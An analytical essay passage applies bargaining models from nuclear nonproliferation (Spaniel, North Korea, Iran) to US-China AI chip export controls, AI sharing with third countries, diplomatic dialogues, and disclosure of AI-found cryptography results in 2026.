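In *Bargaining over the Bomb* (2019), the political scientist William Spaniel models why a state would keep making concessions to a rival in return for the rival not building nuclear weapons. In his model, this arrangement can last because the rival remains able to build them. If the concessions stop, the rival builds the weapons, and the state then has to make even larger concessions.

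In a simple model, two states divide a benefit of 1 every year, and next year's benefit is worth 0.9 times as much as this year's. The weaker state can claim 0.2 a year without nuclear weapons, or 0.5 a year starting the year after it builds them. Building them costs 0.9 once, which is equivalent to 0.1 a year starting that same year. The weaker state will therefore not build them if it gets at least 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 a year. Its rival would rather give it 0.4 than 0.5. Both gain because neither bears the cost of the weapons.

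The rival does better to keep its promise. Cheating by paying only 0.2 this year would save it 0.2, but the weaker state would build, and the rival would then pay an extra 0.1 in every later year. These extra payments are worth 0.9 today.

| Cost of building the weapon | Yearly share needed to prevent it | What the rival saves by cheating | What it later loses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 0 | – | The weaker state would not build anyway |
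| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | The deal lasts |
| 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.18 | The rival cheats and the weaker state builds |

A deal is hardest to sustain when the weapon is very cheap. Restraint then saves so little that the rival would rather keep this year's payment and face a nuclear-armed state later. A state that gives up its ability to build also loses bargaining power. If dismantling some of its plants raised its cost of building from 0.9 to 1.8, its rival could cut the payment from 0.4 to 0.3 without provoking it to build.

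Libya gave up its nuclear program in 2003 in return for better relations with the West. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Qaddafi. An unfinished weapons program might not have saved him, but North Korea's government cited the case as a reason not to disarm.

Stafford and Trager found that payments can break down in a race over AI, because the laggard falls further behind until its threat to race is no longer credible. Spaniel's result differs because the goal of a nuclear program doesn't change. A country that could build a simple atomic bomb in 1995 could probably build one in 2005. AI keeps advancing, so Spaniel's mechanism would work for AI only if the laggard could keep its skills and computing power up to date.

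### North Korea and Iran

Under the 1994 Agreed Framework with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium program at Yongbyon and let IAEA inspectors monitor the freeze. In return, the United States agreed to arrange for two power reactors, with a target date of 2003, and to supply 500,000 tons of fuel oil a year until the first was finished. The two governments also promised to move toward normal relations. According to Miller, the IAEA's analysis in 1992 had suggested that North Korea probably already had enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

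Neither side fully kept its commitments. Oil deliveries were often late, and builders did not pour concrete for the first reactor until August 2002. Meanwhile, North Korea secretly sought equipment for enriching uranium, the other route to a bomb. Kroenig dates Pakistan's first help with enrichment to 1997.

American officials confronted North Korea about the enrichment in October 2002, and the oil shipments stopped after November. In December North Korea expelled the inspectors and moved to restart its reactor, ending an eight-year freeze on plutonium. It announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a bomb in October 2006. North Korea had cheated first, but the United States was the first to openly end its part of the deal.

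As Spaniel's model predicts, North Korea returned to plutonium after the oil stopped. Its secret enrichment while the oil was still arriving is harder to explain, because in the model a recipient does not build weapons while the concessions continue. North Korea may have expected the concessions to end, or thought they were worth too little. It may also have wanted a second route to a bomb so that it could demand better terms.

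The 2015 agreement with Iran relied mainly on relief from sanctions. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, far below the roughly 90 percent typical of weapons, and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. It also removed about two thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and accepted closer inspections. American officials estimated that these limits would lengthen the time Iran needed to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. In January 2016 the United States, the European Union and the United Nations lifted many of their sanctions.

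This time the United States stopped complying first. President Trump left the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran stayed within them until mid-2019, and by April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and UN sanctions returned that September.

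Iran had kept its ability to enrich uranium and used it once the concessions stopped, as Spaniel's model predicts. But the threat of renewed enrichment didn't keep the United States in the agreement. The Trump administration thought sanctions could make Iran accept stricter terms, and the United States could also use military force if they failed. The option to build protects a recipient of concessions only if its rival can't easily destroy that option. A country that is behind in AI would have to worry about losing its imported chips as well as about attacks on its data centers.

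The two agreements also show how much depends on the leading state's domestic politics. Spaniel's model assumes that the same government decides every year whether to keep providing benefits, but an American president can inherit an agreement that they have always opposed.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

AI resembles nuclear power most closely in its supply chain. A few firms design and make the most advanced chips, much as a few firms build most of the world's power reactors. A country that rents foreign computing power, or uses a foreign model through an API, is like one that imports reactor fuel, because its supplier can set conditions and cut it off. A country that has downloaded a model's weights is more like one with its own enrichment plant, because the supplier can no longer cut off its access to the model.

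Suppliers can enforce such conditions only if they agree on them, and competition between nuclear exporters has made agreement harder. Egypt is buying its reactors from Russia and has resisted American pressure to accept the IAEA's stricter inspections. AI suppliers face the same problem, since anyone can download a Chinese model without accepting an American treaty.

The line between civilian and military uses is much clearer for uranium than for AI. The same centrifuges can make fuel for a power station or a bomb, but inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as about enough for one bomb. Nobody has an equivalent figure for AI. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help a hospital fix them or help an army exploit them.

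Copying also makes AI harder to control than nuclear technology. Pakistan's customers received designs and equipment but still needed years to build plants and produce the material for a bomb. Someone who copies a finished model's weights needs only enough computing power to run it.

A 1946 law gave the American government control over the nuclear materials and technology that Baruch and Eisenhower offered to share. American AI belongs to companies, which might object to a treaty that gave away their products. Private ownership could also help, since companies that already sell AI abroad do not want to lose those customers.

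The most important difference may be who receives the help. Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty were mainly ways for great powers to deal with weaker states. Only the Baruch Plan asked a rival great power to give up its own program, and it failed. The nuclear record therefore gives some support for sharing AI with middle powers in return for restraint, but much less for expecting such an offer to persuade China to stop its own AI program.

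### Testing whether an AI bargain could be checked

Governments can test whether inspectors could enforce a treaty before signing one. Two rivals could each declare a few data centers and secretly mix some training runs that the treaty would forbid with permitted work. Each side's inspectors would try to identify the other's forbidden runs without seeing its commercial or military secrets. The number of forbidden runs they missed and permitted runs they wrongly reported would show how much either side could rely on them.

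The speed of detection would matter as much as its accuracy. Suppose inspectors had a 30 percent chance each month of noticing a forbidden program. If the program took a year, as the 2015 agreement was meant to ensure for Iran, they would have about a 99 percent chance of noticing it before it finished. If a forbidden AI system took three months to train, the chance would fall to about 66 percent, and if better methods cut training to one month, it would be only 30 percent. Inspectors would also have to notice the program early enough for the other side to respond.

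Such a trial would not show whether a government could find undeclared sites. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons program in Iraq, and thought that Iraq's chances of getting a bomb by the 1990s depended on a foreign reactor. Miller recounts that Iraq instead acquired enrichment technology, largely in secret. Each government in an AI trial should therefore also hide a large computing project in its own country, and see whether the other could find it from power use, chip purchases and the movements of skilled staff.

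The leader would also need to know how much its help would speed up a forbidden program. Researchers could measure this by giving similar teams of engineers different kinds of help, such as API access, older model weights or training in the leader's methods, and comparing how quickly each team reproduced a capability that the treaty would ban. Political scientists have had to infer the effect of nuclear aid on weapons programs from nine countries that built a bomb.

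## What the leading AI states share and withhold

No treaty obliges the United States or China to share AI, so what they share in late 2026 is some evidence of how leading states behave when sharing is voluntary. This evidence is imperfect because companies own most of the technology and sell it for profit. Governments mostly decide whom the companies may sell to, and on what terms.

### Second-best chips for China

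The United States bars Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, from selling its most advanced chips to China. In December 2025 President Trump announced an exception for the H200, an older chip, and said the United States would take 25 percent of the proceeds. The Commerce Department then issued a rule that lets officials approve such sales case by case if the chips fall below a performance limit (Federal Register, 2026).

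The rule, published in the Federal Register, gives American buyers priority by requiring the seller to report how many of the chips it has shipped within the United States and to certify that exports won't delay any American order. It also sets conditions meant to keep the chips from militaries. The buyer must screen its own customers, an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves, and the seller must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

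Laboratory tests can confirm how powerful a chip is, but not what its owner will use it for. Once the chips are in China, the United States depends largely on the buyer to keep its promises. The United States has more control over a model that runs on American servers.

So far China has shown little interest in buying the H200. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that it was still the best chip China could buy under license, but that few orders had come in. He thought this was because China was trying to build its own chip industry, which he described as probably many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

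Copeland's theory of trade expectations suggests why a laggard might turn down useful technology. A state that comes to rely on trade and then loses it ends up worse off than one that never traded. In his numerical example, a state should start trading only if supply has more than a 60 percent chance of continuing. Chinese buyers have good reason to put the chance lower, since some American senators want Congress to review each license. Low Chinese demand might also have a simpler cause, such as price.

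### The route through other countries

Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could still rent time on them over the internet from data centers in Southeast Asia. Export rules were written for physical goods and did not clearly forbid this.

The Commerce Department moved to stop this on November 16, 2026, the day Trump left for a trip to Asia that included a meeting with Xi Jinping. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that overseas data centers serving companies from China and certain other countries now have to identify their end users. Chip sellers also need additional licenses to supply Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Companies with sales already under way have 90 days to get the new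 licenses, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

Officials were particularly worried about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rented computing power to Chinese firms and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, the United States temporarily let China have more computing power than it wanted to, for the sake of good relations.

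Under the rules, ownership matters more than location. The Trump administration had declined to enforce a Biden-era rule that would have limited chip sales to much of the world. But in May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, told exporters that they still needed a license to supply companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going (BIS, 2026). Under the stricter January rule, officials normally refuse sales to Chinese companies' data centers abroad, even though they may approve an H200 for a data center in China.

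Renting out chips gives the United States more control than selling them only if the chips' owner cooperates. A foreign company that gets its revenue from Chinese customers has little reason to monitor them closely, so the United States could have less control over its best chips in Malaysia than over rented chips at home.

### American AI for friends and customers

The United States is much more eager to supply everyone else. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order creating the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data centers, models, security measures, and applications for fields such as health care or farming. Federal agencies can support the deals with loans, loan guarantees, and insurance, but the companies must still obey export controls.

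Under the order, this help is meant to spread American technology and standards, strengthen relations with allies, and make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. This fits Snidal's argument that a leading state worried about one rival may gain by trading with everyone else.

Buyers pay for what they get, so the program resembles export promotion more than aid. It may still benefit them greatly, since a cheap loan could make a data center affordable. But a government that can't repay a loan gains little from the program, and the poorest countries are the weakest candidates for one designed to win markets. A country that buys more of the package also has more to lose if it is cut off.

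The new licenses show how the two American aims can conflict. Indonesia is a large potential customer, but it is also one of the five countries whose buyers now face additional checks. American companies selling there have to offer a complete package, but its most important part may need a license from the US government.

### China's offers

China presents itself as the defender of countries that American controls shut out. In October 2023 Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which states that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and opposes exclusive groups that obstruct others. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping developing countries build AI skills, with more than 140 co-sponsors. China also promised ten training programs for developing countries by the end of 2025. Training can help officials choose and use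 AI systems, but it doesn't give their countries computing power.

In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. A year later, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The founding members include Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Laos and Indonesia, and the headquarters will be in Shanghai. The organization's stated aims are international cooperation and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair." Xinhua's account mentions no fund, no amount of computing power and no right to particular models, so the signing created a forum where members could later negotiate these.

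China's downloadable models are the most substantial thing it has delivered. No government can take them back, so they protect users from foreign pressure better than an API does.

Chinese companies publish these models partly because free models attract developers and win customers from American rivals. They attach no political conditions and could hardly enforce any, so the models are a poor way to get any one country to show restraint. The United States also receives the models, but Bessent sees them mainly as a danger. He said hackers were using "dangerous" Chinese AI models in cyberattacks and that keeping the American lead was the best defense.

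Indonesia can therefore join China's organization, download Chinese models and apply for American chips to run them on. Its government signed the Shanghai agreement four months before the new American licensing rule, so the rule can't have been its reason for signing. But if American licenses are slow to come, China will have an opportunity to offer its own chips, provided it can make enough.

### The UN and the India summit

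Most countries would prefer not to depend on what two rivals choose to offer. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with its first meeting set for Geneva in July 2026. Governments can use it to discuss how to close gaps in AI skills and resources, among other subjects. The dialogue cannot make a country share anything, and the resolution that created it does not commit anyone to a specific amount of funding.

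The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 paid more attention to access. More than eighty countries and international organizations, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration in favor of spreading AI's benefits widely. It refers to a voluntary charter on wider access to the basic resources for AI. The United States could therefore endorse the declaration in February and add license requirements for one rich economy and four developing and middle-income ones in November without breaking any obligation.

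At the summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a $3 billion global fund to help developing countries build AI skills and computing capacity. That is a quarter of the reported value of Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia. Such a fund would be the clearest case of sharing money rather than technology, but Guterres was requesting contributions, not announcing pledges.

The American government distrusts such bodies in any case. After the Washington summit in September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance," as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The United States has also asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI. A country that wants American technology will therefore probably have to deal directly with the American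 government or American companies.

### What the rivals discuss

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. At the Washington meeting they set up a regular dialogue on AI, which both governments agreed to call "super intelligence." The White House said the dialogue was for exchanging views on "risks and benefits," according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The two leaders also agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, though the White House did not define an incident. They agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications as well, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

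Benefits are thus nominally on the agenda, but the concrete plans address AI's dangers. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping people in charge of them (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He did not propose sharing models, profits or better chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

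Warnings and test methods are easier to exchange because each side gains from the other's competence. An American data center is safer if Chinese developers can tell when a model is about to attack it. But in the race model by Stafford and colleagues, better safety methods can tempt states to use powerful AI sooner.

The most important result from Shenzhen may be a promise about how the United States and China will use AI in their militaries. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. In 2024, President Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

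China's account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and said that AI must always remain under human control, but it does not mention an agreement on military decisions. Neither account describes a way to check compliance. Checking would be hard, because an officer who approves every AI recommendation within seconds is still technically involved. The promise would also do little to reassure a state lagging in AI that fears deliberate conquest, since people could still order an attack.

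### One discovery published, another withheld

Whoever finds a new way to break codes faces an unusually stark choice about sharing it. They can keep it secret and use it to read other people's messages, or publish it so that everyone can switch to better codes.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal Claude model had found in lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to resist quantum computers. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (The Record, December 2026) reports that one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems.

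The attack is an algorithm for quantum computers that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than exponentially. For a problem of size 1,000, a typical quasi-polynomial formula gives about 10³⁰ steps, while an algorithm whose steps double with each unit of size would take about 10³⁰¹. A panel of outside cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (November 2026), found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack does not break the standards set by NIST, the American standards agency, but the panel expected the attack to improve. On December 3, NIST said it remained confident in its standards.

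In the same week, American officials urged organizations to move to newer codes faster because of other, unpublished discoveries that affect cryptography now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat." The Record (December 2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed these discoveries were separate from Anthropic's papers.

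Everyone, including the Chinese government, could therefore read the lattice results in full. American officials knew enough about the unpublished discoveries to issue a warning, and the British agency knew enough to tell them apart from Anthropic's work, but the public and China received only the advice to hurry.

Self-interest can explain both sharing and withholding. Suppose a secret code-breaking method is worth 3 to a state because it can read its rival's messages, but the state would lose 10 if the rival found the method too. If publishing would let everyone change codes in time, the state does better to publish when the rival has more than a 30 percent chance of finding the method. A rival whose AI is a few months behind may well find it soon, so a state has more reason to publish when its lead is small.

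A warning without the method is a compromise. It gives banks and hospitals time to change their codes before criminals learn the details, which is a good reason for secrecy even if no government wants to spy. It also gives the rival time to protect itself, so the method loses much of its value to spies as people act on the warning. (Anthropic, a company with a reputation to protect, published the lattice papers, so they are weaker evidence about how a government would choose.)

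### Which view the pattern fits

| Item | What it passes on | Recipient | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 chips | Resources, for payment | China | Licenses available, few orders |
| Best American chips, sold or rented | Resources | China | Withheld |
| American AI Exports Program | Resources and access, for payment | Allies and third countries | Government support for sales |
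| Chinese downloadable models | Access, free | Anyone | Delivered |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Not yet settled | Mostly third countries | Agreement signed |
| UN fund for AI | Money | Poorer countries | Requested |
| US–China dialogue | Knowledge of tests and incidents | Each other | Agreed in outline |
| Lattice cryptography papers | Knowledge | Anyone | Delivered |
| Unpublished code-breaking discoveries | A warning only | Anyone | Details withheld |

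American policy fits the case for a wide lead better than any other view. The United States offers its technology to friends and customers but holds back what would most help its rival. The stated purpose of the November rule is to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models, so it is not limited to military uses. Grieco's account of relative gains predicts this policy toward a rival that could turn its gains into military strength.

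The H200 sales are harder to explain on that account, because a leader that cared only about its lead would refuse them. A better explanation is commercial interest, along with the hope some American officials have expressed that Chinese developers will stay dependent on American chips. The sales look a little like Stafford and Trager's technology-sharing bargain, in which the leader hands over older discoveries, but China has not agreed to stay out of the race in return, and the American government collects a share of the price.

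No government has offered its rival a share of AI's future profits, and neither leader has accepted the kind of burdensome guarantee that Patell and Guest propose. The promise on military decisions demands little and would be easy to break. China has received neither the large transfers nor the binding promises that a laggard may need to keep the peace, yet it has not responded with open force. This is mild evidence that China doesn't yet expect a disastrous shift in power, though it would show the same restraint if it were simply waiting.

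Third countries have so far behaved as the weak states in earlier examples did. Malaysia's government said it welcomed investment in data centers but would not let anyone use the country to get around export controls. It also began investigating whether companies had re-exported chips, although its own law permits this. Malaysia's response looks more like compliance than resistance. Indonesia has maintained ties with both sides.

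### What would tell the views apart

The next change in the gap between American and Chinese AI will help test two views of what leading states share. Stafford and Trager's model implies that the United States should offer China more as it becomes a more serious threat, up to the point where China would rather race. The relative-gains view implies that the United States should withhold more. If Chinese models caught up in 2027, an American offer of better chips in return for limits on Chinese training runs would lend considerable support to the first view, while tighter export controls would favor the second.

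Chip licenses offer a simpler test. Each time Nvidia releases a better chip, the United States could let China buy the next-best one, which would keep the gap roughly constant, as the bargain requires. If the limit stays at the H200, the gap will grow with every new generation of chips. If the limit rises whenever Nvidia's sales are weak, that would suggest that revenue explains the policy better than either theory does.

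China's willingness to share AI will be tested if its companies take the lead, because publishing their best models for download would then mean giving up an advantage. A company that is behind loses little by giving away a model that isn't the best in the world, and may win customers with it. If Chinese companies stopped releasing their best models once they were ahead, their earlier openness would look like a way of catching up.

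Competition between the United States and China may also explain much of what third countries now get. If China closed its models and the United States then raised its prices or added political conditions, that would show that access had been cheap more because of rivalry than concern for the recipients. Aid to a country with a tiny market, no useful minerals and no other supplier would be better evidence of generosity. A guarantee of restraint would be the easiest to recognize, because it would have to include either something foreign inspectors could check or something valuable that the leading state would lose by breaking its word.
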